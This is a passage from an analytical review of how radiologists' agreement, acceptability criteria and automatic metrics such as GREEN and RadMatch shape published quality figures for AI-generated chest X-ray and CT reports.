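Phadke and colleagues argue that the low agreement is probably not a measurement problem. They attribute it to legitimate differences in how clinicians judge a case, how they like to communicate and what they choose to emphasise. They conclude that impression quality has no single objective standard and that developers should adapt models to each user instead of aiming for one ideal output.

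This is plausible for preferences. Raters left comments on 150 of their 680 ratings, and half of the reasons concerned the level of detail. Texts can differ in detail and still mean the same thing to a doctor. *Reporting Practice Matters* used a language model to rewrite chest X-ray reports in other styles, for example with fewer normal findings or different terms. Radiologists judged that 98.8% of 480 rewritten reports would lead to the same clinical decisions as the originals. One radiologist can prefer the shorter of two such reports and another the longer without either being mistaken.

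Disagreement about correctness is harder to attribute to taste, because an impression that reports a stable tumour when the findings describe a growing one is wrong whatever the reader prefers. Radiologists can reasonably differ about borderline cases, such as whether "likely metastasis" goes too far, and untrained raters may have used the word "correct" in different senses. But some of the disagreement may have come from one radiologist noticing a mistake that another overlooked, as often happened with the planted errors in Guangzhou. Since nearly all the correctness scores were at the top of the scale, the low alpha is weak evidence for any explanation.

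Phadke and colleagues do not describe any repeat ratings by the same radiologists. Such ratings could have helped separate stable differences in judgment from careless or arbitrary scores.

The argument also weakens the paper's conclusion that AI impressions can match human ones in quality and safety. If the tuned model had made clearly more mistakes than the radiologists and the raters had noticed them, both raters would have tended to mark down the same impressions, and alpha would have been higher. An alpha near zero means that the scores contain little information about differences between impressions. Similar average scores can't show whether there were few differences in correctness or the raters didn't reliably find them.

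The conclusion that quality depends on the user suits a company that sells a model tuned to each user. Rad AI (2026) uses the study in a promotional leaflet, where Del Gaizo says that both customization and accuracy mattered to radiologists. He may be right, and the authors' near-total rejection of GPT-4.1 is consistent with his claim. But testing customization would require comparing a model tuned on a radiologist's own reports with one tuned on a colleague's, and the Moffitt study had only the first.

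## Choosing between AI and human reports, and deciding what is acceptable

The clinicians at Moffitt chose between impressions. Several other teams have asked radiologists to judge a chest X-ray report as a whole, by saying either whether it is better than a colleague's or whether it is good enough to use. These judgments are quick to make and easy to publish as a percentage, but the percentage depends heavily on how the researchers combine the raters' answers and where they set the cutoff.

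*Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (2023), the paper on Google's medical model Med-PaLM M, describes a side-by-side comparison of reports for 246 chest X-rays. Only one radiologist, picked at random from a pool of four, judged each case, so the results cannot show whether the four would have agreed on it.

### One favourable radiologist or two

Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, gave each case to two radiologists to test Flamingo-CXR, a Google model whose results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The model is now outdated, since it had only 400 million parameters and took one frontal X-ray at reduced resolution as input, but the way the researchers counted the radiologists' verdicts is still instructive.

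The raters were 16 certified radiologists in India. For each case, they saw the X-ray and two unlabeled reports, the original and the AI's, in random order. They chose the more useful report or said that neither was better. The 304 US cases came from MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset from a Boston hospital, and the other 250 came from a hospital group in India. Most cases in both sets were abnormal.

The preprint's results section shows that in over 60% of cases in each dataset, at least one of the two radiologists preferred the AI report or called the two reports equivalent. The abstract describes all of these cases as preferences for the AI report. The AI report was at least equivalent in 43% of the individual US ratings and 60% of the Indian ones.

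A stricter rule would require both radiologists to be favourable. With two raters per case, that share follows from the other two:

both favourable = 2 × (share of favourable ratings) − (share of cases with at least one favourable rater)

Both radiologists preferred the original report in 38% of the abnormal US cases, so at least one rated the AI report "favourable", meaning preferred or equivalent, in the other 62%. At least one did so in about 90% of the normal cases, which gives about 65% for the US data as a whole. The table compares the three rules. Only the last US figure comes from the formula, while Tanno and colleagues report the 77% directly.

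| Rule | All US cases | Normal Indian cases |
|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist favourable | about 65% | about 90% |
| Share of individual ratings | 43% | about 85% |
| Both radiologists favourable | about 21% | 77% |

Whether one or both radiologists must be favourable to the AI report hardly matters for the normal Indian X-rays, but it changes the US result threefold. The one-rater rule can also be used to favour the original reports. If both radiologists were favourable to the AI report in only 21% of US cases, at least one preferred the original in the other 79%.

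The US figures are close to what two raters would produce if their ratings were unrelated. If each was favourable 43% of the time regardless of the case, at least one would be favourable in 1 − 0.57² = 68% of cases and both in 0.43² = 18%. Kappa for whether the original was better is therefore roughly 0.1, although the published figures are too rounded to show much more than that it was low. A researcher could raise the share of cases with at least one favourable rating to 94% just by hiring five such raters per case.

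The final version of the study seems to have used a slightly different rule. According to the systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, at least half of the study's raters found the AI report equivalent or better in 77.7% of 300 cases in one dataset and 56.1% of 303 in the other. An evenly split panel therefore still counts as a success for the model.

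Some of the disagreement probably arose because the raters had only one frontal image, while the people who wrote the original reports also had the patient's history and earlier scans. The raters therefore had to guess whether a statement such as "unchanged since the last exam" was right. The US reports were also more detailed and less templated than the Indian ones, so raters' personal preferences could differ more.

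Errors explain only part of the preferences. In a separate task, radiologists corrected the same kinds of report and found an average of 0.29 clinically significant errors per AI report on abnormal US cases, against 0.10 in the originals. A given rater can therefore have found such an error in at most 29% of those AI reports, yet 57% of all US ratings favoured the original. At least about half of these preferences must have had another reason. Omissions are a likely one, because raters marked an error by selecting a passage they disagreed with, which is hard to do for a finding that is missing from the report.

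Tanno and colleagues also had radiologists compare the corrected AI reports with the originals. At least one of two new raters found the corrected report equivalent or better in 80% of the Indian cases and 66% of the US ones, up from 63% and 54% before correction. In about a third of the US cases, both raters still preferred the original to the corrected draft. The researchers attributed this partly to ordinary variation between raters and partly to clumsy edits, such as replacing a whole sentence with the word "Cardiomegaly".

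### Three consultants in Queensland

An Australian pilot study found the same 43% with a different model and different raters. In *Pilot Retrospective Evaluation of an AI Chest X-ray Report Generator*, Nicolson, Cooper and colleagues had three consultants compare an AI report with a radiologist's report for each of 120 chest X-rays. The consultants could again choose either report or no preference. They preferred the AI report or had no preference in 43% of the 360 ratings.

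All three consultants chose the same option for 36% of the X-rays, and kappa was 0.128. The 36% is hard to interpret without knowing how often three people would agree by luck. If they picked among the three options at random with equal probability, the second and third raters would each match the first one time in three:

P(all three agree) = 3 × (1/3)³ = 1/9 ≈ 11%

Agreement of 36% is less impressive than it looks on this basis, because the consultants favoured the radiologist's report, which received 57% of their choices. If each consultant chose it at about that rate, all three would choose it by chance in 0.57³ = 18.5% of cases. They would agree by chance on one of the other two options in another 2% to 8%, depending on how the remaining 43% of choices divides between them. Chance agreement would therefore be about 20% to 27%.

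In general, chance agreement is the sum of the cubes of the options' shares. It is smallest when the shares are equal, because when they are unequal, the popular options add more to the sum than the unpopular ones subtract.

The p-value for kappa was 0.0086, so the agreement was probably not pure luck, but it was still weak.

The consultants' reasons may explain this. They tended to prefer the radiologist's reports for completeness and accuracy, and the AI reports for readability. Two consultants could fully agree on these strengths and still choose differently because they value readability differently. If they give only an overall verdict, this difference in priorities looks like disagreement about the report.

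The counting rule would matter here too. All three consultants agreed in 36% of cases, so they cannot all have preferred the radiologist's report more often than that. At least one of them must therefore have been favourable to the AI report for at least 64% of the X-rays. Under the rule in the Flamingo-CXR abstract, the 43% figure would have been 64% or more.

Nicolson and colleagues call an AI report "acceptable" if the rater preferred it or had no preference. This definition is demanding, because a usable report fails if the rater finds the radiologist's slightly better. Other researchers call a report acceptable if a radiologist could sign it, perhaps after some editing, and they find much higher percentages of acceptable reports.

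### Where to draw the line

Hwang and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital used two such definitions in a study published in *Radiology* in September 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, seven thoracic radiologists independently judged reports by KARA-CXR, a model from the Korean company Soombit.ai, without a reference report. A report met the standard criterion if it was acceptable as written or after minor revision, and the stringent criterion only if it needed no revision.

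The X-rays came from 1,539 people in intensive care, an emergency department, health checkups and a public outpatient dataset, according to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026). The comparison with human reports left out intensive care. Under the standard criterion, 88.4% of the AI reports and 89.2% of the human reports were acceptable, and the difference was not significant. Under the stringent criterion, the radiologists did clearly better, with 75.7% of their reports acceptable compared with 66.8% of the AI reports.

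Both results come from the same ratings. Subtracting the success rate under the stringent criterion from the rate under the standard one shows that 21.6% of the AI reports needed a minor revision, compared with 13.5% of the human ones. Nearly all of the difference between the two results comes from these reports, which count as successes under the standard criterion but as failures under the stringent one.

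AuntMinnie's headline uses the standard criterion. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI and Chest X-Rays* probably refers to the same study, but it gives the share of AI reports accepted without modification, which was 64%. In that article, the radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong cites the figure as a sign that radiologists still revise many drafts.

A stricter standard of acceptability does not always favour the human reports. In *CXR-LLaVA* (2025), the model nearly matched radiologists on reports acceptable without revision but fell well behind when reports needing minor revisions also counted as acceptable. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), another Korean study, tested five models, and the best, AIRead, beat the radiologists on both criteria.

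| Model | Standard criterion: AI and human | Stringent criterion: AI and human |
|---|---|---|
| KARA-CXR | 88.4% and 89.2% | 66.8% and 75.7% |
| CXR-LLaVA | 72.7% and 84.0% | 51.3% and 54.0% |
| AIRead | 84.5% and 74.3% | 58.2% and 43.5% |

CXR-LLaVA's reports tended to be either acceptable as written or unacceptable. Raters found 22% of them unacceptable, compared with 12% of the human reports, but only 21% needed a minor revision, compared with 30% of the human reports. KARA-CXR's reports fell short in minor ways. Publishing the share of reports at each grade would show this difference, which either criterion alone can hide.

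Which reports count as acceptable should depend on whether a radiologist will review them. If a radiologist checks every draft, a minor revision takes a few seconds, and the standard criterion, which accepts reports that need only minor revision, is reasonable. The CXR-LLaVA paper uses the same criterion to define "successful autonomous reporting", which is odd because no one would be there to revise a report issued without human review.

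Neither criterion shows which errors the raters tolerated. In Hwang and colleagues' study, they found about 89% of both the AI and the human reports acceptable, although the two sets had very different errors. The AI reports identified 81.2% of the X-rays with abnormalities that needed follow-up, compared with 59.4% for the human reports. But the AI reports also had many more false alarms, with a specificity of 81.0% compared with 93.6%. In a survey, most of the radiologists said the AI reports were not yet reliable enough to replace human ones.

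We also can't tell from an average over seven raters how many reports all seven would accept. If 88.4% is the share of individual ratings that accepted an AI report, the share of AI reports accepted by all seven could be anywhere from 19% to 88%. It would be 19% if each rejection fell on a different report, and 88% if all seven raters rejected the same reports.

### Agreement about what is acceptable

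Lim and colleagues measured agreement at the same hospital, using the same two criteria. Three thoracic radiologists, with one, two and four years of experience since their fellowships, rated six reports for each of 478 emergency patients. Five reports came from AI models and one from the radiologist on duty. The raters saw the X-ray but not the source of each report.

On their scale, a report that is acceptable as is could be signed immediately. One that needs minor revision may have awkward phrasing or leave out a finding's severity, and one that needs major revision may omit a finding or mislead the reader. The stringent cutoff, between acceptable as is and minor revision, therefore depends mostly on wording and detail, while the standard cutoff, between minor and major revision, depends mostly on facts. Since house style affects wording more than facts, we might expect raters to disagree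 more about the stringent cutoff.

In the supplement, Lim and colleagues report that all three radiologists agreed on whether a report was acceptable for 61.1% of reports under the standard threshold (Fleiss' kappa 0.415) and 61.9% under the stringent one (kappa 0.476). Under either threshold, the verdict on nearly four reports in ten depended on which radiologist was asked. The three work in one department and may share a house style, so a more mixed panel could well disagree more about the stringent threshold.

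On the human reports alone, the three raters agreed about as often under the standard criterion (59.4%) as under the stringent one (59.0%), but kappa was 0.292 under the standard criterion and 0.444 under the stringent one. This is the prevalence effect again, since the raters accepted 74% of these reports under the standard criterion and 44% under the stringent one.

Reporting style may explain some of the differences between models. The radiologists' reports had a median of five words, AIRead's had ten, and those by Google's MedGemma had 275. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that Korean raters, who are used to concise reports, may favour that style. AIRead also learned partly from reports by Korean hospitals, and it comes from Soombit.ai, with which at least one author is affiliated. AIRead's advantage over the human reports went beyond style, however. Judged against same-day CT scans, it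 found 68% of the pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs), while the radiologists' reports mentioned 43%.

The raters' scores for clarity of language show how an average can hide disagreement. On average, the three radiologists rated 69.7% of MedGemma's reports as good or excellent, but they all agreed on whether a report met that standard for only 15.3% of them. Kappa was −0.338, far worse than chance. One of the three had systematically marked down MedGemma's long lists. The figures are consistent with two radiologists finding most of the reports clear and the third finding hardly any of them clear. If so, the average didn't reflect any one rater's view, and adding a fourth rater with the third's tastes would have lowered it to about half.

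Acceptability also varies too much between studies to serve as an absolute grade. Human reports met the stringent criterion 75.7% of the time in Hwang and colleagues' study but only 43.5% of the time in Lim and colleagues' study. The patients in Lim and colleagues' study all had fever or respiratory symptoms, whereas the earlier study included healthy people at checkups. Acceptability also depended on the patients within the later study, where the raters accepted 60.4% of the human reports on patients under 65 without revision, but only 29.8% of those on older patients. A company can therefore get a high acceptability score for its model by choosing healthier patients. Only comparing the model's reports with human reports on the same X-rays, judged by the same raters, protects against this.

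### Standards that change during a study

Raters' standards may also change over time. Hong and colleagues had five radiologists use AI-generated drafts from KARA-CXR to report a public set of 756 chest X-rays. During the experiment, the share of drafts they approved without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* (September 2025). The average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds.

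The model did not improve in the meantime, so either the X-rays or the radiologists changed. Easier X-rays are an unlikely explanation. The radiologists accepted 68.9% of the drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones, a gap of 16.3 points, so the share of normal X-rays would have had to grow by about 34 points to raise acceptance by 5.6 points.

The radiologists may have learned what to expect from the tool. Someone who has read a few hundred drafts knows that the model's "mild cardiomegaly" is usually right, or that its odd phrase for a healed fracture means the same as their own, and stops rewriting such wording. The radiologists may also have lowered their standards and accepted vague wording or small omissions that they would have fixed in the first week. Some may have begun to trust the drafts and look less carefully at the images, which is more dangerous because they would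 not know what errors they were accepting.

The extra approvals alone cannot explain the faster reading. If the whole saving of 6.5 seconds per X-ray came from the additional 5.6% of drafts approved unedited, each of those drafts would have had to save almost two minutes, which is over four times the original reading time. The radiologists must also have become faster on drafts that they would have treated the same way at the start. Practice with the software would have that effect, but so would spending less time looking at the image, so the faster reading does not settle the matter.

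Hong and colleagues write that the growing comfort with unedited drafts "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports". This is some evidence against a serious decline in care, but only about one draft in 18 changed from edited to unedited. If a fifth of those contained a mistake the radiologist would have caught earlier, the error rate in the final reports would rise by about one percentage point, which is easy to miss with 756 X-rays. A lower standard for wording would not show up in diagnostic accuracy. The researchers call for studies of whether long exposure to AI reports shifts radiologists' thresholds for acceptance.

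Such a study could give the radiologists the same drafts early and late, some sound and some with planted errors. Radiologists who had learned the tool would accept more of the sound drafts but no more of the faulty ones, while those who had lowered their standard would accept more of both. The acceptance rate would need to be measured separately for each kind of draft, because the overall rate would rise in either case.

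A drift of 5.6 points is more than half the 8.9-point gap between AI and human reports under Hwang and colleagues' stringent criterion. If raters judged all the human reports one month and all the AI reports the next, a change in how they rate could account for much of such a gap, or hide it. Lim and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting the six reports in random order, so any drift affected all the sources about equally.

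## Counting errors for benchmarks of report quality

When radiologists judge whether a report is acceptable, each sets their own threshold. Counting errors seems more objective, and researchers who develop automatic metrics rely on these counts. An automatic metric is a program that scores a candidate report against a reference report, so a team can compare AI systems on thousands of reports without hiring radiologists to read them.

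Older metrics mostly measure overlap in wording. BLEU and ROUGE-L look for shared word sequences, so a candidate that turns "no effusion" into "effusion" loses very little. Newer metrics use a language model to look for differences in meaning. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, describe one that counts the findings on which the two reports match and the clinically significant errors in the candidate:

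GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

A candidate with three matched findings and one significant error scores 0.75.

To validate a metric, researchers ask radiologists to count the errors in a set of candidate reports, run the metric on the same reports, and calculate the correlation between its scores and the counts, usually as Kendall's tau-b. A good metric gives its worst scores to the reports in which the radiologists counted the most errors, but it doesn't have to find the same errors or the same number of them. The researchers then compare the metric's correlation with the correlation between different radiologists' counts, which they use as the standard for expert performance.

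### Three benchmarks

The most widely used set of error counts is ReXVal, which Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. More than 230 publications cite it. It pairs the reference report for each of 50 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR with four candidate reports, for 200 pairs in total. The candidates are real reports on other patients, not AI output, and each is the closest match to the reference according to one of four automatic metrics.

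Six board-certified radiologists, all co-investigators in the project, counted the errors in every candidate. They sorted the errors into six categories: a false finding, an omitted finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make, and an omitted comparison that describes a change. In each category they counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately.

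Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, built the newer RadPref benchmark to test their own metric, also called CRIMSON, which uses a language model and weights errors by severity. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated two candidates for each of 100 chest X-ray reports, from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference), and listed each candidate's errors with their severity. *CRIMSON* describes a mixture of candidates, including AI-written reports, random reports on other patients, and references edited by a language model. But Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, report that every pair in the released data consists of one report by Google's MedGemma and one by a GPT model.

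Corbière and colleagues made the third benchmark, MetricEval-BodyCT, because the existing ones covered only chest X-rays. They took 100 CT reports, half on the chest and half on the abdomen and pelvis, and had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, write three candidates for each. The model rewrote the reference in the same style for all three and inserted between zero and seven errors in each, so the candidates are similar in length and differ only in content.

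Two of four board-certified radiologists compared each of the 300 candidate reports with its reference, without knowing which errors the model had planted. They recorded each error they found and whether it would change the patient's management or follow-up. The 1,582 errors they recorded over 600 readings are the ground truth. In the Guangzhou proofreading study, the planted errors were the ground truth, but here they serve only to make the candidates differ.

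### Total errors and significant errors

The table gives the tau-b between experts on each benchmark, with two other figures that help interpret it. The 0.81 comes from Ostmeier and colleagues, and the rest comes from Corbière and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Experts' agreement on total errors | Experts' agreement on significant errors | Share of errors called significant | Correlation of total errors with candidate's word count |
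|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 0.81 | – | 71% | 0.59 |
| RadPref | 0.89 | 0.77 | 52% | 0.21 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 0.69 | 0.40 | 29% | 0.02 |

The agreement figures for ReXVal (0.81) and the CT benchmark (0.40) aren't directly comparable, because the first is for total errors and the second is for significant errors. On total errors, the CT radiologists reached 0.69, so the benchmarks differ by only 0.12 on the same kind of count. The remaining 0.29 of the gap is the difference between the CT radiologists' agreement on total errors and their agreement on significant errors in the same reports.

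Even the 0.12 is doubtful, because it isn't clear what the 0.81 measures. Ostmeier and colleagues also write that the correlation between experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on the same examples. If those are the values for pairs of radiologists, their average cannot be 0.81. The 0.81 may instead compare each radiologist with the whole panel, as the same results table does for the metrics. That correlation would tend to be higher because a panel's average is less noisy than one radiologist's counts, and higher still if the average included the radiologist's own counts. If so, the correlation between two ReXVal radiologists was at most 0.64, slightly lower than the correlation between the CT radiologists.

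The ReXVal radiologists' counts were also further apart than 0.81 suggests. On average, two of them differed by 0.83 significant errors per report, when the average report had only 1.17. The two who were furthest apart differed by 1.37, though they could still rank the reports similarly.

### Length and mixed quality

Any two radiologists will rank a candidate report that matches the reference almost word for word above one that describes a different disease. A benchmark with many such easy pairs will show high agreement, even if the same radiologists would disagree about two mediocre reports.

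Length can produce this kind of contrast too. A long report borrowed from another patient mentions more things that the reference doesn't, so radiologists count more errors in it. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, pooled the reports from all 50 ReXVal studies and found that the error counts correlate with report length at 0.546. Corbière and colleagues report 0.59 for the candidate's word count. A program that only counted words would therefore do better on ReXVal than BERTScore, an established metric that compares the meaning of words in context and reaches 0.49.

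Two radiologists who both count more errors in longer reports will agree to some extent even if they never flag the same error. But report length can't account for most of the 0.81. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.546 with length would by itself produce a tau-b of at most about 0.4 between two raters.

With pooling, a metric can also score well by distinguishing between X-rays. Some X-rays are complicated and all four of their candidate reports have many errors, while others are normal and their reports have few. Schwartz and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing only candidates for the same X-ray. The table compares their results with the pooled results that Corbière and colleagues list.

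| Metric | Tau-b, all reports pooled | Tau-b, same X-ray only |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.13 |

ROUGE-L is the extreme case, because it looks moderately good across the whole dataset but is useless for choosing among four reports on one patient. A developer comparing AI systems needs to make that kind of choice. The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the second covers only false findings and omissions. The four candidates for an X-ray are also all close matches to the reference, so they may differ too little in quality for any rater to rank them reliably. Schwartz and colleagues don't report the radiologists' agreement on the same restricted comparison, so we don't know how far that agreement would fall.

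RadPref is evidence against attributing too much of the agreement among experts to report length. Its experts had the highest agreement, at 0.89, although word count correlates with their error counts at only 0.21. The wide range in report quality explains this agreement better, because a candidate report could be anything from equivalent to the reference to dangerous.

The number of errors per report also varies widely in the CT benchmark, even though style and length are controlled. Sixteen candidates have no planted errors, 84 have one or two, 100 have three or four, and 100 have five to seven. The radiologists recorded an average of 0.1, 1.3, 2.7 and 4.2 errors, respectively. Corbière and colleagues calculated that a scorer who knew only how many errors the model had planted, and never read a report, would agree with the radiologists' totals at 0.70, as well as the radiologists agreed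 with each other. Controlling style and length prevented those features from raising agreement, but the large differences in the number of errors remained and probably kept agreement on the total fairly high.

The radiologists agreed at 0.82 on the number of hallucinated findings, by far the most common type of error, so they generally noticed the same additions even in long CT reports. The greater length and complexity of these reports might also lower agreement, because a body CT report covers a dozen organs, with measurements and comparisons for several, and a tired reader can easily miss a changed word. But complexity may matter more for judging the importance of an error than for finding it.

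### Errors that were meant to matter

The model was supposed to plant only clinically significant errors. The radiologists called just 29% of the errors they logged significant.

Most of the difference comes from hallucinated findings, which made up 57% of all logged errors. The radiologists considered 71% of them insignificant. Corbière and colleagues point out that an added finding is often benign. A reader who learns of a small simple kidney cyst, for example, will do nothing about it. Abdominal reports, where harmless incidental findings are common, had more errors than chest reports (841 vs. 741) but fewer significant ones (198 vs. 262).

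The radiologists agreed that many of the model's errors were trivial, but they did not agree well on which reports contained the important ones (tau-b = 0.40). Without a settled list of important errors, we can't conclude that the model misjudged what matters. Planting an error in a report only guarantees that the text changed, not that the change matters.

The low share of significant errors also reduces the measured agreement by itself. Suppose that two radiologists find exactly the same errors and then call each one significant at random, with probability p. The expected correlation between their counts of significant errors is:

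r = pV / (pV + (1 − p)M)

M is the average number of errors per report, and V is the variance of that number across reports. On the CT benchmark, M is about 2.6, and the averages for the four groups of candidates suggest that V is around 2. With these values, r is about 0.24 when p is 0.29, and it would be about 0.45 if p were 0.52, the share on RadPref. Two people labelling errors at random would look almost twice as consistent only because they called more errors significant.

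This is an ordinary correlation, not quite the same as tau-b, but the comparison is still useful. The CT radiologists' 0.40 is higher than random labelling would give, so they shared some idea of what matters. Part of the gap between 0.40 on CT and 0.77 on RadPref would exist even if both groups were equally good at judging significance.

The fall in agreement on CT from 0.69 to 0.40 occurred within one set of reports and one set of raters, so it must come from the judgment of significance and the arithmetic that goes with it. The length and style of the reports and the difficulty of finding errors in them were the same for both counts. The data can't show why judging significance lowered agreement so much more on CT than on RadPref, where the fall was only from 0.89 to 0.77.

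Those two benchmarks differ in too many ways to show how much of the difficulty comes from CT. The scans and the radiologists were different. The RadPref radiologists graded false and missing findings by urgency, and those they called urgent or actionable counted as significant errors, whereas the CT radiologists made a yes-or-no judgment. The CT errors may also have been unusually hard to sort, since the model was supposed to make only significant errors and may have produced few that were obviously trivial or obviously dangerous. The attendings who scored 25 known discrepancies on the RADPEER scale had a similar problem. A chest X-ray benchmark made in the same way as the CT one, with the same four radiologists, would isolate the effect of CT.

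Agreement can be low for chest X-rays too. Schwartz and colleagues had two board-certified radiologists mark false findings and omissions in 200 reports, half written by AI and half by radiologists, on 100 chest X-rays. The two readers' agreement on which of each X-ray's two reports had more omissions, measured by tau-b, was 0.386 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.55). For the combined count of errors, the intraclass correlation for a single reader was 0.21.

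Part of the reason may be that these readers judged the reports against the X-ray, while the raters for the three benchmarks only compared two texts. High agreement on ReXVal or RadPref doesn't show that the same raters would agree about the image.

### The same metrics on new reports

A high correlation on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation*, trained a metric called RadEval and tested it on ReXVal. On two subsets of 50 reports, its Spearman correlation with the radiologists' counts was 0.79 and 0.81. (Spearman's is another correlation between rankings, and it usually comes out higher than Kendall's.)

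They then collected their own counts, published as *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* (Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, 2024). An AI model wrote one report for each of 100 chest X-rays, 80 of them abnormal. Two board-certified radiologists compared these reports with the references and counted errors in ReXVal's six categories, plus two more for uncertainty that the AI report had added or left out. They worked separately at first, then discussed each report and agreed on a joint count.

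On these reports the metric's correlation with the radiologists was 0.29 for total errors and 0.18 for significant ones. Calamida and colleagues trained several versions of RadEval, and the results on the two datasets may come from different versions. But they also tested RadCliQ, an existing metric that combines several older ones, on both datasets, and its correlations were lower on RadEvalX too. They were 0.68 and 0.73 on the two ReXVal subsets, and 0.33 and 0.19 for total and significant errors on RadEvalX.

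RadCliQ had an advantage on ReXVal because its developers built it using the ReXVal radiologists' error counts. RadEval indirectly had some of the same advantage, because some versions learned to predict RadCliQ scores. These advantages probably explain part of the drop.

New raters may explain some of the rest, but the reports also differ. ReXVal's candidates are human reports chosen for their similarity to the reference, while RadEvalX's are reports that an AI model wrote from the image. RadEvalX's X-rays also come from a different collection. RadEvalX's radiologists would have had to count errors in ReXVal's reports to isolate the effect of the raters.

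Calamida and colleagues say that different radiologists often gave different scores despite efforts to make the scheme objective. They released only the agreed counts, so nobody can calculate how much the radiologists differed or what correlation a good metric could have reached.

GREEN's tau-b with radiologists was also lower on later benchmarks. It was 0.63 on ReXVal, but Corbière and colleagues list it at 0.18 for significant errors on RadEvalExpert, a set of 624 AI-written chest X-ray texts, and at 0.16 on the CT benchmark. GREEN's developers designed it for chest X-rays, so the low correlation on CT is less surprising than the one on RadEvalExpert.

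### Reaching inter-expert agreement

Papers on new metrics often report that the metric agrees with radiologists about as well as radiologists agree with each other. Corbière and colleagues claim this for RadMatch, which uses a language model to list the findings in both reports, match them, and grade each difference by clinical significance. They make the claim for ReXVal and for significant errors on the CT benchmark, and their results support it in both cases.

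| Count | Experts with each other | RadMatch with experts |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, total errors | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| RadPref, total errors | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| RadPref, significant errors | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, total errors | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Reaching inter-expert agreement means very different things in the first and last rows. If there were no ties, a tau-b of 0.81 would mean that two rankings put about 90% of all pairs of reports in the same order. A tau-b of 0.40 would mean 70%, and chance alone would give 50%. A metric that reaches inter-expert agreement at 0.81 can sort the reports in that dataset reliably. If agreement is only 0.40, a metric that reaches it predicts one radiologist's judgment about as unreliably as another radiologist would.

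On the CT reports, RadMatch met the standard for significant errors but clearly missed it for total errors, even though it agreed with the radiologists more on the total (0.53 against 0.45). It met the standard for significant errors because agreement among the radiologists fell much further than its own from total to significant errors. A metric can reach parity with experts more easily on a benchmark where the experts disagree more.

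A metric can meet the 0.40 standard without distinguishing significant errors from insignificant ones. Corbière and colleagues used a single prompt to have the language model behind RadMatch count significant errors. Its counts correlated at 0.42 with the radiologists' counts of significant errors, enough to claim inter-expert agreement, but at 0.46 with their counts of insignificant errors. The model was apparently counting errors of every kind. RadMatch did separate the two, with correlations of 0.45 for significant errors and 0.17 for insignificant ones, and this is better evidence of its quality than the comparison with the experts.

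Each radiologist's counts contain noise, so a metric that captured only what two radiologists' counts have in common could agree with each radiologist better than they agree with each other. The reliability ceiling is therefore higher than the inter-expert figure, and RadMatch's 0.45 may still leave considerable room for improvement.

A standard of 0.81 is demanding, but it is unclear how Ostmeier and colleagues calculated it, so the comparison is hard to interpret. They use two different standards. They call GREEN's 0.63 competitive with the range of 0.48 to 0.64 between experts, and they call the 0.79 from GREEN's plain error count statistically indistinguishable from the experts' own result, which is 0.81 in their table. The first comparison favours the metric if, as it seems, GREEN's score is compared with the combined counts of six radiologists, while each radiologist is compared with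 only one colleague. A fairer test would leave out one radiologist at a time and compare both that radiologist and the metric with the average of the other five.

The actual counts make GREEN look less like a typical expert. Its count of significant errors differed from a radiologist's by 1.02 on average, while two radiologists' counts differed by 0.83. Ostmeier and colleagues describe this as within the boundaries of the difference between experts, but their figures for individual pairs show that only one of the six radiologists was about as far from the others as GREEN was, at 1.04. The other five were between 0.70 and 0.90.

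RadMatch also ranks the CT reports better than it counts their errors. It counted 1.15 significant errors per report, while the radiologists counted 0.77. On RadEvalExpert it undercounted, with 2.18 against the radiologists' 3.94. Publishing RadMatch's counts as a measure of safety would therefore be misleading.

In a separate check, three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted but only 75 of the 100 it had called significant, so agreement was again lower on significance. The radiologists saw RadMatch's decisions before making their own, much as a RADPEER reviewer sees a colleague's report, so even the 75% may be higher than independent judgments would have given.

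Whether a metric matches the experts can also depend on which expert the researchers choose. Schwartz and colleagues compared nine established metrics with each of their two readers separately, on the 100 AI-written reports. When ranking reports by omissions, CheXbert-F1, which checks for a fixed list of conditions, put 64.2% of pairs in the same order as Reader 1, and Reader 2 did so for 65.6%. Researchers who used Reader 1 as the standard could therefore have reported that the metric had reached expert agreement. Against Reader 2, CheXbert-F1 scored 51.6%, compared with 62.7% for Reader 1, and none of the nine metrics was significantly better than chance.

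## Narrowly defined rating tasks and language models as raters

The radiologists who rated the CT benchmark agreed fairly well on how many errors a report contained, but much less on how many were significant. Other researchers have asked narrower questions that leave a rater little to decide, and agreement on these can be close to perfect.

### Six questions about a resident's draft

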